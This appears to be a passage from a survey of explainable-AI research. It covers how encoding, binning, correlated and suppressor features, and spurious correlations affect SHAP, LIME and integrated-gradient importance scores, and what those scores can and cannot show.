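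Qu, Guo and Wang stress that even a pattern that passes their tests may not be faithful to the model. In their own experiments, such a pattern can't fully describe what the classifier does, because the classifier has a weight for each word and nothing that corresponds to repeating brand names or staging a family story. It gives "Chicago" the same weight in a hotel's name as in "my sister lives in Chicago".

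The gap is even clearer for "problems". The Amazon classifiers ignored stopwords, very common words that developers often remove, and standard stopword lists include "no" and "not". The classifiers therefore probably never received the "no" in "no problems". Customers' use of the phrase explains why training gave "problems" a positive weight, but not how the trained model scores a review. Someone who thinks the model detects "no problems" would expect "nothing but problems" to lower the score, but "problems" would raise it.

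A true pattern can still help someone decide when to overrule the model. Lai and colleagues point out that in a review of a New York hotel, "Chicago" may be a specific point of comparison, a detail that suggests a real guest. A classifier trained on the Chicago reviews would count the word against the review, but a person who knows why it usually signals a fake can see that the reason doesn't apply here.

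### When a score conflicts with what a professional believes

The people in these experiments had no firm views about words like "Chicago", but professionals often have strong beliefs about the features in their own field. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment at a public employment service, where counselors assess how likely job seekers are to remain unemployed for a long time. The counselors saw a model's risk score, then entered their own assessment and their confidence in it. At some job centers, they also saw SHAP scores for the main factors behind the model's estimate.

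Counselors made worse decisions when the explanation showed a feature they held a conflicting belief about. Suppose a counselor believes a university degree protects people from long unemployment, but the explanation lists a degree as raising someone's risk. According to Wan and colleagues, the explanation draws the counselor's attention to the disputed feature and away from other relevant ones, so the counselor gives it too much weight as a cause. The researchers assigned explanations to job centers rather than to individual counselors, so differences between centers may have affected the results. Even so, the experiment is closer to ordinary use than the studies of hotel reviews, because the counselors were doing their own jobs.

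The result also complicates Chen and colleagues' finding about people who catch a model's mistakes by disputing how it used a feature. This helps if the model has misused the feature but does harm if the feature is predictive for a reason the person doesn't know, and the two cases look the same in a list of SHAP scores.

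## How much does the way a feature is encoded change its importance?

An importance score for age depends partly on how age is encoded. A lender's table may contain exact ages, decades, or only "under 50" and "50 and over". Developers usually choose an encoding for reasons unrelated to explanation, and they rarely record the choice next to the scores. Someone who disputes a score, as the employment counselors did, may partly be disputing the encoding.

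Three encoding choices are especially common. Binning replaces a number with the range it falls in. One-hot encoding gives each category its own column of ones and zeros. Merging puts several categories under one label, for example when developers group small racial categories under "other".

Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) prove in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* that a feature keeps its Shapley value under a smooth, reversible recoding, such as standardizing incomes, if the model's formula changes to match. The proof doesn't cover binning ages or merging groups, which can't be reversed, or one-hot encoding, which changes the number of features.

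### One fact, two scores

Hwang and colleagues give the example of a medical model with one column for "smoker = yes" and another for "smoker = no". A nonsmoker has a 0 in the first column and a 1 in the second. Both columns record the same fact, but an explanation may give each a large score, as if they were separate reasons for a low risk of lung cancer. Or it may give one column a large score and the other a small one.

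A linear model shows how arbitrary the split can be. Suppose smoking adds 2 to the log odds of lung cancer, and one patient in five smokes. The table shows three formulas a developer could end up with and the Shapley values each gives a nonsmoker, with average feature values as the baseline.

| Formula | "Smoker = yes: 0" | "Smoker = no: 1" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × yes | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 − 2 × no | 0 | −0.4 |
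| 1 + yes − no | −0.2 | −0.2 |

All three formulas give 2 for every smoker and 0 for every nonsmoker, so no test of the model's outputs could tell them apart.

The two scores always sum to −0.4 here, which is a reason to add them. Pyreal adds such scores, as do Hwang and colleagues when they calculate the importance of race. But *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls it a "common misconception" that the sum is the Shapley value of the original feature. The sum can differ from that value when a model includes interactions, as in the house-price example, and the extra columns then also change the scores of features that nobody recoded.

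The error can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Amoukou and colleagues simulated a model with one categorical feature and three numerical ones. In one case, the categorical feature's summed score changed sign depending on whether they gave every category a column or left out one redundant column. They fix this by treating all of the categorical feature's columns as a single feature, present or absent as a whole, before calculating any scores.

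Separate columns can also lead LIME to create impossible cases, such as people with two occupations or none, if it alters each column independently. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) avoided this by applying SHAP and LIME to 12 ordinary features and converting them to the model's 106 columns afterward. This also gave occupation one score instead of 15.

### Grouping ages and merging races

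Hwang and colleagues used American census data to measure the effect of binning. In one dataset, a model used eight features to predict whether people in Virginia earned more than $50,000. For one person, exact age had a SHAP score of 0.99, the largest of any feature. They then divided ages into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced each age with the median age in its range. Age's score fell to 0.37, the fifth largest, although the model had not changed.

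Binning a feature can change its importance, partly because a bin can make an unusual value look ordinary. If a lender sees few applicants as young as 30, an age of 30 may get a high importance score. The same applicant's age may get a low score when it is encoded as "under 50", because that describes most applicants.

The largest shifts, of up to 20 ranks, occurred when the researchers trained a new model on each version of the data. Where age had been the most important feature, it often fell three to five places. The explanations may still be faithful, because a model that receives only broad age ranges has less information about age and may really rely on it less. Consistent with this, age became more important as the number of bins increased.

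Merging categories can have an even stronger effect. In data on public health insurance, putting White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero. Other groupings had mixed effects. When the income data had one category for Asian people and another for everyone else, race was the most important feature for fewer people, but its average score among those people rose. Choices like these can hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute, intentionally or not.

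### Comparing the change with noise

SHAP and LIME usually test a random sample of altered inputs, so their scores vary from run to run. A change in a score means little unless it is larger than this variation, called the noise floor. Patel measured the noise floor and checked whether binning changed the scores by more than that.

Patel trained a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, to predict income from 1994 census data, then kept the model fixed. Patel divided ages into 3, 5 or 10 bins, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people, and replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin. Patel then used SHAP and LIME to explain predictions for the same 120 people with exact ages and with each of the six binnings. The table shows the median change in the score for age, divided by the noise floor.

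| Bins | SHAP | LIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.15 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 |

SHAP's score for age moved by more than the noise floor in all six conditions, and LIME's did in two. In the other four, LIME's ratios below 1 mean that someone comparing two ordinary LIME runs could not distinguish the effect of binning from chance. Binning may still have had an effect in those conditions, because Patel used the same random draws before and after binning, while the noise floor compares runs with different draws.

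A change can also exceed the noise floor and still be too small to matter. SHAP scores in this experiment are in units of probability. The median change was about 2 percentage points with three equal-width bins, but with ten bins it was only about 0.1 points, which is too small for most readers to care about.

The table doesn't show that LIME is more reliable. LIME was about five times as noisy as SHAP when Patel put them on a common scale, so noise may have hidden a real effect. LIME also fits a straight line to outputs that now change in steps, which may smooth the steps away. SHAP scores must add up to the model's output, so any change in the output has to appear in some feature's score. LIME can instead absorb the change in the constant term of its formula. Patel's experiment can't separate these explanations.

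Binning hardly changed the model's predictions. The predicted class changed for between one and seven of the 120 people, depending on the bins, and AUC, a measure of how well the model ranks people by income, fell from 0.914 to 0.910 at worst. Yet depending on the condition, between 45 and 94 percent of people kept the same predicted class while their SHAP score for age changed by more than 95 percent of the changes due to noise did. A developer who checks only accuracy after changing a feature's format would miss these changes in the explanations.

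### A binned age is a different age

These results may seem to show that SHAP can explain the same prediction in two conflicting ways. Patel proves that something else is happening:

SHAP(f∘q, x, B) = SHAP(f, q(x), q(B))

Here f is the model, x is the person whose prediction SHAP explains, and B is the comparison group, whose members supply values for missing features. The function q replaces an age with the midpoint of its bin, and f∘q means applying q and then running the model. The left side explains the model with a binning step in front of it, while the right side explains the original model for a person and a comparison group with binned ages.

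The two sides are equal because SHAP builds each test case by taking some values from x and the rest from someone in B. Binning the age in the finished test case gives the same result as binning both people's ages beforehand. Patel checked this on 12 people in two conditions, and the scores matched exactly.

Sorting ages into three equal-width bins replaces every age under about 41 with 29. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to the probability of a high income for each year of age, and the comparison group's average age is 39 both before and after binning. A 19-year-old's age then gets a score of 0.01 × (19 − 39) = −0.20 with exact ages and 0.01 × (29 − 39) = −0.10 with bins. Both scores describe the model correctly, but the binned score is the one a 29-year-old would get.

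The same is true of Hwang and colleagues' example, where the model received the median age in each of 12 ranges. The fall from 0.99 to 0.37 therefore isn't evidence that SHAP misreported how the model used the age it received. The score misleads because a reader will assume that "age: 0.37" refers to the person's actual age.

The identity doesn't hold for LIME, which makes altered copies of the input with exact ages and fits its linear formula to those ages even when the model receives binned ages.

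### Why the two studies differ on rankings

Binning barely changed the order of the features in Patel's experiment. The median rank correlation between the rankings before and after was at least 0.979 (1 means an identical order) in every condition. For the typical person, the top three features stayed the same. These results seem hard to reconcile with shifts of 20 ranks.

Part of the difference probably comes from how the researchers counted. Hwang and colleagues' income data have only eight features, so a shift of 20 ranks is possible only if they ranked one-hot columns separately. If many of those columns have scores near zero, a small change can move age past many of them. Patel ranked 12 whole features. Hwang and colleagues' shifts of up to 20 ranks were also the most extreme cases in a large dataset and came from retrained models, while Patel reports medians for one fixed model.

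Rank correlation is also a poor measure of what happens to a single feature. If age fell from first to fifth among 12 features and the four below it each moved up one place, the correlation would still be 0.93. Patel's lowest median correlation, 0.979, is what would result if age moved two places and the other features stayed in the same order. With three equal-width bins, SHAP's rank for age moved by at least one place for 80 percent of people. The stability of the top three features is better evidence that readers who want only a short list would notice little change.

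Feature ranks change more easily when the scores are close together, and sometimes chance alone is enough to change them. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP on fixed models with a new sample of 100 comparison cases each time. For one declined loan applicant, the top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account and credit history in another. In a larger credit dataset, pairs of runs on the same type of neural network produced different top features 43 percent of the time. In two small datasets, the top feature stayed the same in about 96 to 97 percent of runs.

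These reruns also suggest that Patel's noise floor may be too low. It appears to reflect only the random choice of feature combinations, with the same 40 comparison people each time. Redrawing those people would probably have raised the floor, and some of the smaller effects of binning might then not have exceeded it.

Making the explanation repeatable solves only part of the problem. Hwang and colleagues also summarized the comparison data as clusters, which made repeated runs agree much more closely. But in the larger credit dataset, the resulting top three features often differed from the top three calculated with all the training data.

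### LIME's own bins

By default, LIME bins a table's numerical features even if the developer hasn't, dividing each into four ranges with roughly equal numbers of cases. It then records a 1 if an altered copy falls in the same range as the original case and a 0 if it doesn't. Patel turned this setting off because it would have binned the exact ages too.

Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, analyze how this affects the scores. Grouping a feature into ranges hides the differences within each range, and recording only whether someone falls in a particular range also hides the differences among the other ranges. Suppose a model gives applicants a 0.2 probability of approval if they are under 30, 0.5 if they are between 30 and 50, and 0.9 if they are over 50. For a 40-year-old applicant, LIME's linear formula distinguishes only "30 to 50" from "not 30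 to 50". It can't show that approval becomes more likely with age, or where the model's decision changes from rejection to approval.

The score also depends on which altered copies happen to be in the "not" group. If the model uses only age and LIME weights all copies equally, the score for "30 to 50" is 0.5 minus the average output for the other copies:

| Copies outside the range | Their average output | Score for "30 to 50" |
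| --- | --- | --- |
| Half under 30, half over 50 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Three-quarters under 30 | 0.375 | +0.125 |
| Three-quarters over 50 | 0.725 | −0.225 |

The applicant, the model and the bins are the same in every row, but the score changes sign.

Sokol and Flach derive the general result for ordinary least squares, a basic version of LIME's regression. With two features, the scores θ₁ and θ₂ and the constant term θ₀ satisfy three equations:

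θ₀ + p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ = ȳ

θ₀ + θ₁ + r₁θ₂ = ȳ₁

θ₀ + r₂θ₁ + θ₂ = ȳ₂

Here p₁ is the share of all copies that match the applicant's range on the first feature, and r₁ is the share of those that also match on the second. The average output is ȳ for all copies and ȳ₁ for those that match on the first feature. p₂, r₂ and ȳ₂ are defined the same way with the two features swapped.

These equations use only the numbers of copies and their average outputs. The boundaries between the other ranges don't appear, so placing them carefully is wasted effort. Sokol and Flach conclude that more than three bins per feature may bring no benefit, since the edges that matter most are those around the applicant's own range. They also describe two sets of bins that would give identical scores with suitable samples, even though one follows the model's decision boundary and the other ignores it.

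They propose replacing the bins and the linear formula with a decision tree. A tree can place its cuts where the model's outputs change, and can separate younger applicants from older ones instead of combining them as "not 30 to 50". In the example above, it could split at 30 and 50 and report all three probabilities.

Sokol and Flach measured how similar the outcomes were within each region that the bins or the tree created. On house prices, a tree with 80 regions did better than quartile bins with 441. On diabetes data, a tree with 224 regions did better than bins with 428. Some of this advantage is expected, because trees are designed to create uniform regions and the researchers scored them on the same data they used to fit them. The outcomes were also true values from the datasets, not a model's outputs.

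The comparison didn't involve any readers, who might find a cut such as "income below $43,217" hard to interpret. Sokol and Flach say that ranges should be meaningful to people as well as faithful to the model. For local explanations, they recommend fitting a separate tree around each applicant, but this could make two applicants harder to compare, since their explanations might use different ranges.

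### The same problem in images

Hiding part of a photograph requires a similar choice. When Sokol and Flach covered all but one patch of their dog photograph, the model still recognized the dog if the cover used average colors, but not if it was black. In the 2024 version of the test, giving each patch a random color lowered the probability of "Eskimo dog" from 84 percent to 56 percent. The edges between the patches still showed much of the dog's outline.

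Patch size also matters, because small patches tend to have nearly uniform colors, so covering them with their average color changes little. Sokol and Flach argue that this casts doubt on a famous demonstration of LIME, in which Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The average color of a patch of snow is off-white, so painting over the patch with that color hardly removes the snow, and LIME could underestimate how much the classifier relied on it.

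### What a report of importance scores has to disclose

Patel argues that the record of an explanation should include how developers prepared the data, and Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover these decisions. A reader needs to know how each feature was encoded for the model and for the explanation method, including the edges of any bins, the value that stands for each bin, and any merged categories. For one-hot columns, the report should state whether the software grouped them before calculating the scores or added up their scores afterward. If the explanation used a different encoding from the model's usual one, the report should give the model's output under both.

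The settings of the explanation method also matter, including the comparison cases, how the method hides features, and whether LIME added its own bins. The report should show how much the scores and ranks vary over several runs, because either can change while the other stays nearly the same. Binning changed Patel's scores but had little effect on their order, while in Hwang and colleagues' 2026 reruns, small changes in the scores reordered the top features.

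For the 19-year-old in the example above, an entry might read: "Age: −0.10, ranging from −0.11 to −0.09 over five runs. The model uses exact ages, but this explanation replaced all ages from 17 to 41 with 29. The comparison group was 100 people drawn at random from the training data. With exact ages, the score is −0.20." None of these studies tested whether people would read or understand such an entry, but it would let the applicant see that the first score was calculated for someone ten years older.

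## When does an understandable feature give a false account of the model or the world?

A reader can understand every feature in an explanation, know how developers encoded it, and still draw a false conclusion from the scores. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure and is equally common at every age. Blood pressure also rises with age in healthy people, so a good model for predicting the disease subtracts the pressure that is normal for a patient's age, which gives age a negative weight. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a case like this. A doctor who saw the weight might conclude that old age protects against the disease.

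### Features that cancel noise

Age is a suppressor variable in this example, meaning a feature that has no statistical link to the target but helps a model cancel noise in another feature. The simplest case has two features:

x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine a brain recording with two channels. The first picks up the brain activity of interest, z, plus the patient's heartbeat, d, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. The signal z is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the target y equals z. The noise d is independent of z and averages zero.

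Suppose x₁ = z + d, x₂ = d and y = z. The model x₁ − x₂ always predicts y correctly, because (z + d) − d = z. It gives x₂ a weight of −1, equal in size to the weight on x₁, although x₂ is unrelated to y and cannot predict it alone.

If z = 1 and d = 2, then x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the baseline. With a baseline of zero, the scores are 3 and −2, which sum to the correct output of 1. Integrated gradients give the same scores. If d is −2 instead, the scores are −1 and 2, and the heartbeat channel appears to be the only evidence for the right answer.

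These scores correctly describe how the output changes if someone changes x₂ and holds x₁ fixed. But in the world, a stronger heartbeat would change both channels and leave the output unchanged. The scores are also an unreliable guide to where the brain activity is. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used a classifier's weights to locate a brain function might cut in the wrong place.

In their second example, the best classifier gives the unrelated channel twice the weight of the informative one. The informative channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, the unrelated channel has 0.04, and the classifier's combination of the two has 0.92. But comparing raw weights exaggerates the problem, because the unrelated channel varies much less. Multiplying each weight by its channel's standard deviation gives about 1.8 for the informative channel and 0.8 for the other, so the informative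 channel would have larger Shapley values on average.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a more general version of the two-feature problem. LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations all give the suppressor some importance. So does permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much worse the model predicts. SHAP does this with both random and matched draws, as the example above shows if d follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2:

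| Method, for a case where z = 1 | x₁ | x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley values, random draws, d = 2 | +3 | −2 |
| Shapley values, random draws, d = −2 | −1 | +2 |
| Shapley values, matched draws, d = 2 | +0.82 | +0.18 |
| Shapley values, matched draws, d = −2 | +0.38 | +0.62 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

With matched draws, x₂ gets credit because it becomes useful once x₁ is known. A heartbeat reading alone contains no information about z, but it helps separate signal from noise in the other channel.

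The last row shows a remedy that Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues proposed for linear models. It reports how strongly each feature varies together with the model's output. Here the output is z, which is unrelated to d, so x₂ gets zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to other models. Its method fits a linear model around one input, as LIME does, and then converts that model's weights in a similar way. On a benchmark of simulated data, it gave suppressors less importance than other methods did.

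Much of this research assumes that a method should give importance only to features with a statistical link to the target. This rule is too strict when features interact. Suppose the target is whether two coins land on the same side. Neither coin alone is linked to the target, because a match is equally likely whether that coin shows heads or tails. The rule would therefore give each coin a score of zero, even though predicting a match requires seeing both. A suppressor's nonzero score is an error only if the reader takes it to mean that the feature predicts the target by itself.

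### Tests on text and images

Real data rarely come with a list of the features that carry information, so researchers build datasets in which they know what those features are. Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) did this for text in *GECOBench*. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic novels and wrote a male, a female and a non-binary version of each. For example, "She touches the heart of her aunt" became "He touches the heart of his uncle". Models had to classify the versions, and only the altered words could distinguish them.

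The trained versions of BERT labeled between 90 and almost 100 percent of test sentences correctly. The researchers measured what share of the total importance each explanation method assigned to the altered words. The share was below 25 percent for most methods when the researchers had altered only the words for a sentence's subject, and it was often higher when they had altered every gendered word. Integrated gradients did best for BERT, but no method did as well as a list of each word's covariance with the label, which ignores the model.

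Some of the importance assigned to other words may accurately reflect how BERT makes its predictions. BERT was pretrained on a large body of text in which many ordinary words go with one gender, and explanations were more accurate for a small model trained only on the sentences in this dataset. In the version with altered subjects, a model also needs the other words to identify the subject. The covariance list had an advantage too, because the relationship between words and labels in this dataset is mostly linear. Still, the experiment shows that readers can't assume the highlighted words are the ones that distinguish the labels, even when the model is almost always right.

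Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran a similar test with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In one dataset, they added a translucent watermark to 80 percent of the dog photographs and 20 percent of the cat photographs, so the watermark helped distinguish the two. They added it to half of each in a second dataset and to none in a third. They then trained networks on each dataset and applied five explanation methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP.

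The importance maps marked the watermark as highly important in every case. Its presence in a test image explained over 45 percent of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while whether it had been a clue in training explained at most 3 percent. The maps also closely resembled the output of an edge-detection filter, which uses no model. Someone who saw the watermark highlighted would probably conclude that the network had learned a shortcut, and would be wrong about two of the three kinds of network.

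Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly respond to conspicuous parts of an image, but some of the importance assigned to the watermark may have been real. Networks trained on images without watermarks classified animals less well when some of the test images had one, with AUC falling from 0.90 to between 0.85 and 0.87. The watermark evidently affected their outputs, even though these networks had not learned to associate it with dogs.

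### Two columns with the same information

Correlated features cause a different problem, which is easiest to see when two features are identical. Suppose a lender records each applicant's income twice, from the application form and from a tax return, and the two figures always agree in its data. The table shows the scores that three models give an applicant whose income is $10,000 above average. Income is measured in thousands of dollars, and the baseline is the average of each feature.

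| Model | Income on the form | Income on the tax return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form | +10 | 0 |
| Tax return | 0 | +10 |
| 2 × form − tax return | +20 | −10 |

As with the two columns for smoking, the models give the same output for everyone in the data. In the last model, a higher income on the tax return appears to count against the applicant.

The Shapley values in this table come from random draws and are true to the model. They show how the three models differ, which would matter if the two columns disagreed. If an applicant exaggerated her income on the form by $10,000, the first model's output would rise by 10, the second's would not change, and the third's would rise by 20. Matched draws, which are true to the data, give each column +5 for all three models because either column alone reveals the applicant's income.

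Chen and colleagues, whose loan and gene examples illustrated this choice earlier, think most explanations should aim to be true to the model. They also show that how developers train a model can make the choice matter less. For the gene data, they tried Elastic Net, a related method that spreads its weights across a group of correlated features. Explanations that used random draws then spread the credit across the group too.

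*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear (each can stand in for the other), no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Equally good models can rank the two features in opposite orders, so a ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two features unranked.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Scores that accurately describe the data can still be wrong about causes. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana and colleagues, gives the best-known example. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

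Asthma patients with pneumonia really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals knew they were in danger and often sent them straight to intensive care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of other patients die, and that 5 percent of asthma patients die with intensive care but 20 percent would die without it. A model trained on data that records asthma but not the care will correctly predict a 5 percent risk for asthma patients. If a hospital used that prediction to send them home, their risk would rise to 20 percent.

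Here intensive care is a step between asthma and survival. People usually call this confounding, though strictly a confounder is a third factor that affects both the feature and the outcome. In both cases, a variable missing from the model creates a link that a reader may mistake for a direct effect, and no calculation on the model alone can reveal the mistake.

The readable feature helped in this case because doctors knew enough about asthma to see that the rule couldn't be a fact about the disease. The researchers decided against using a more accurate neural network because it might have learned the same pattern, and others like it, without anyone being able to see them. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that let people inspect and edit each feature's contribution, and it had learned the asthma pattern too. This protection depends on a reader who knows the subject and finds the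 direction of the effect surprising, so doctors would probably miss a misleading link that fit their expectations.

### "Spielberg" and "nobody"

Text models learn similar links from single words. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained a linear model on 10,662 sentences from film reviews. Its strongest signs of praise included "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also "Spielberg". Its strongest signs of criticism included "boring" and "failure", but also "Seagal" (the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal), which had a larger weight than "failure".

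A score for "Spielberg" can be faithful to the model, which does raise its output when the name appears. But the score doesn't show that the name expresses praise, or that the model will keep working when the director makes a bad film. Customers will probably keep writing "no problems" in good reviews, but a director's reputation can change with one release. Such links can also harm people. Wang and Culotta point out that names of ethnic groups may become signs of a toxic comment because those groups are often targets of abuse.

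Their method for finding such words compares similar sentences. For each sentence s that contains a word w, the software looks for the sentence s* with the most similar surrounding words but without w. It then averages the difference in their labels, which are 1 for praise and −1 for criticism:

τ(w) = (1/N) × Σ (y(s) − y(s*))

Here N is the number of sentences that contain w. The phrase "it's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence, and its match, "it's rare to see a movie that", comes from a negative one. This pair adds 2 to the sum for "refreshing". A phrase about "the direction of Spielberg" matches one about "the direction of Kevin". Both are positive, so the pair adds nothing to the sum for "Spielberg".

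The average alone could not separate the two kinds of words well, partly because many words have no close match. Wang and Culotta therefore trained a second classifier on details of the matches, using 200 to 300 hand-labeled words. Its AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing, so it can flag words for a person to check but can't replace that check. Removing the flagged words could make the original classifier more accurate on sentences where those words mislead, such as a negative sentence that mentions Spielberg.

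This kind of link is harder to notice when the word seems relevant. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues showed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) that words such as "nobody" often reveal the answer, because crowdworkers tended to write contradictions by adding a negation. A classifier given only the second sentence was right about 67 percent of the time on one popular dataset, compared with about a third for random guessing.

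A high importance score for "nobody" in a contradiction can mislead readers. They expect the word to matter, so they may take the score as evidence that the model compared the two sentences, but the word would also score highly for a model that ignores the first sentence. Deleting the first sentence and running the model again would help distinguish the two possibilities.

### When readers treat an explanation as advice

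Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people assume that a factor an AI system uses to predict an outcome also causes it. They asked 93 people to imagine advising a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary, and to consider nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant and a penthouse apartment. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third also got an explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

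People who saw explanations were more willing to recommend that Tom acquire these things to raise his salary (p < .001 against each of the other groups). But they did not rate the factors significantly higher as predictors of salary than did people who saw only the prediction (p = .36). The explanations seem to have changed beliefs about what would happen if Tom acted, without changing beliefs about which people earn more. The explanations made no significant difference for a degree or for working in the private or public sector, which most people already considered good ways to earn more.

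In a second experiment with 271 people, some also read a warning that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations do not show what causes a higher salary. Among people who saw explanations, the warning reduced willingness to recommend the factors (p = .01) to about the level of people who saw only the prediction.

Tešić and Hahn describe the effect in their first experiment as relatively small, and they used counterfactual explanations instead of importance scores. People are more likely to infer causation from a sentence that starts "If Tom had owned an office plant" than from a bar beside the words "office plant", so importance scores may mislead them less. The warning is also limited because it casts equal doubt on every feature, although a degree may really raise a person's salary.

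### Proxy features

If a lender deletes race from its data, the model may still recover much of the same information from a proxy feature, such as an applicant's postcode. The explanation could score postcode accurately, and everyone would understand what the feature means, but a reader looking for racial discrimination would find nothing. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) found in *"How do I fool you?"* that explanations which seem accurate and mention only acceptable features can lead people to trust an untrustworthy model.

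Matched draws tend to give importance to features that a model doesn't use, and this can serve as a partial check here. Chen and colleagues used health data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but matched draws gave it some importance because it is correlated with the inputs. The same calculation could show that a model's output depends on race through other features, though Chen and colleagues note that simpler tests of correlation can also find proxies.

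A nonzero score for race would show only that race helps predict the model's output. This could happen because postcode is a proxy for race or because incomes differ between racial groups. The score can't settle whether either is acceptable, because that is a legal and moral question.

Readers can make the opposite mistake when a protected attribute is one of the inputs. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that a model may use such an attribute only to remove its influence from another feature. Suppose two groups of applicants are equally able, but a hiring test understates one group's ability by 10 points. A model can correct this bias by adding 10 points to that group's scores. Group membership is a suppressor in this model, but its importance score might look like favoritism. Removing group membership to make the explanation look fairer would bring back the 10-point penalty.

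### A limit on predicting what a change will do

Even readers who care only about the model may misread feature-importance scores. Someone who sees "income +0.2" may expect the output to rise further if income rises. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients can be no better than random guessing at predicting such changes.

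Their theorem covers every method that has two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores sum to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

The theorem also needs one condition on the data and one on the models. In the data, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include some values outside the range of changes the reader is asking about. The class of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behavior in question near the input with straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

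Now suppose a reader wants to know whether a small rise in income would raise or lower the output, and uses any rule at all that relies on the scores. Sensitivity is the probability that the rule detects a fall when there is one, and specificity is the probability that it correctly reports a rise. Both refer to the worst case among all models in the class. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

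Tossing a coin already achieves equality, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each. Always answering "fall" does too, with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

If a model has only one feature, completeness forces that feature's score to equal the output minus the average output over the baseline. Suppose the feature is income, and the probability of approval is 0.6 at $40,000 and averages 0.4 over the baseline. Income then scores +0.2, whether the probability is rising or falling at $40,000. A positive score therefore doesn't show that earning more would raise the probability of approval. A score of zero doesn't show that income makes no difference either, since the output at $40,000 may just happen to equal the average.

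This is a worst-case result, and it might not hold for the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and tested whether the scores predicted the direction of the effect, or whether the effect was large. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because they describe the model's behavior near the input. No method did well on images, although the features there were single pixels, whose individual scores few people would try to interpret.

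The test of direction was also unnecessarily strict for SHAP, because it used only the score and not whether the feature's value was above or below average. If a linear model's output rises with income, everyone with a below-average income gets a negative score for income, even though earning more would raise the output for all of them. A reader who knew the average could allow for this. Integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average, as one would expect if this was part of the problem. The objection doesn't affect the theorem, which allows the reader's rule to use the input and the baseline.

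### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues do not conclude that people should give up on explaining models. They recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs. To find out whether the output responds to a feature, for example, the software can try n random changes within the range of interest. If the output can't change faster than a known rate L, the probability of detecting an effect is

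1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Here δ is the largest change in the feature, and ε is the smallest effect that matters. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the test detects an effect more than 90 percent of the time using five runs, and it never gives a false positive. The number of runs needed rises steeply when features may act together, to about 20,000 for ten features at once.

Direct tests like this work best when someone already has a feature in mind. A table with hundreds of columns, or a long document, allows too many changes to test them all. The theorem rules out relying on importance scores in place of these tests, but in practice the scores may still help people choose which changes to test first.

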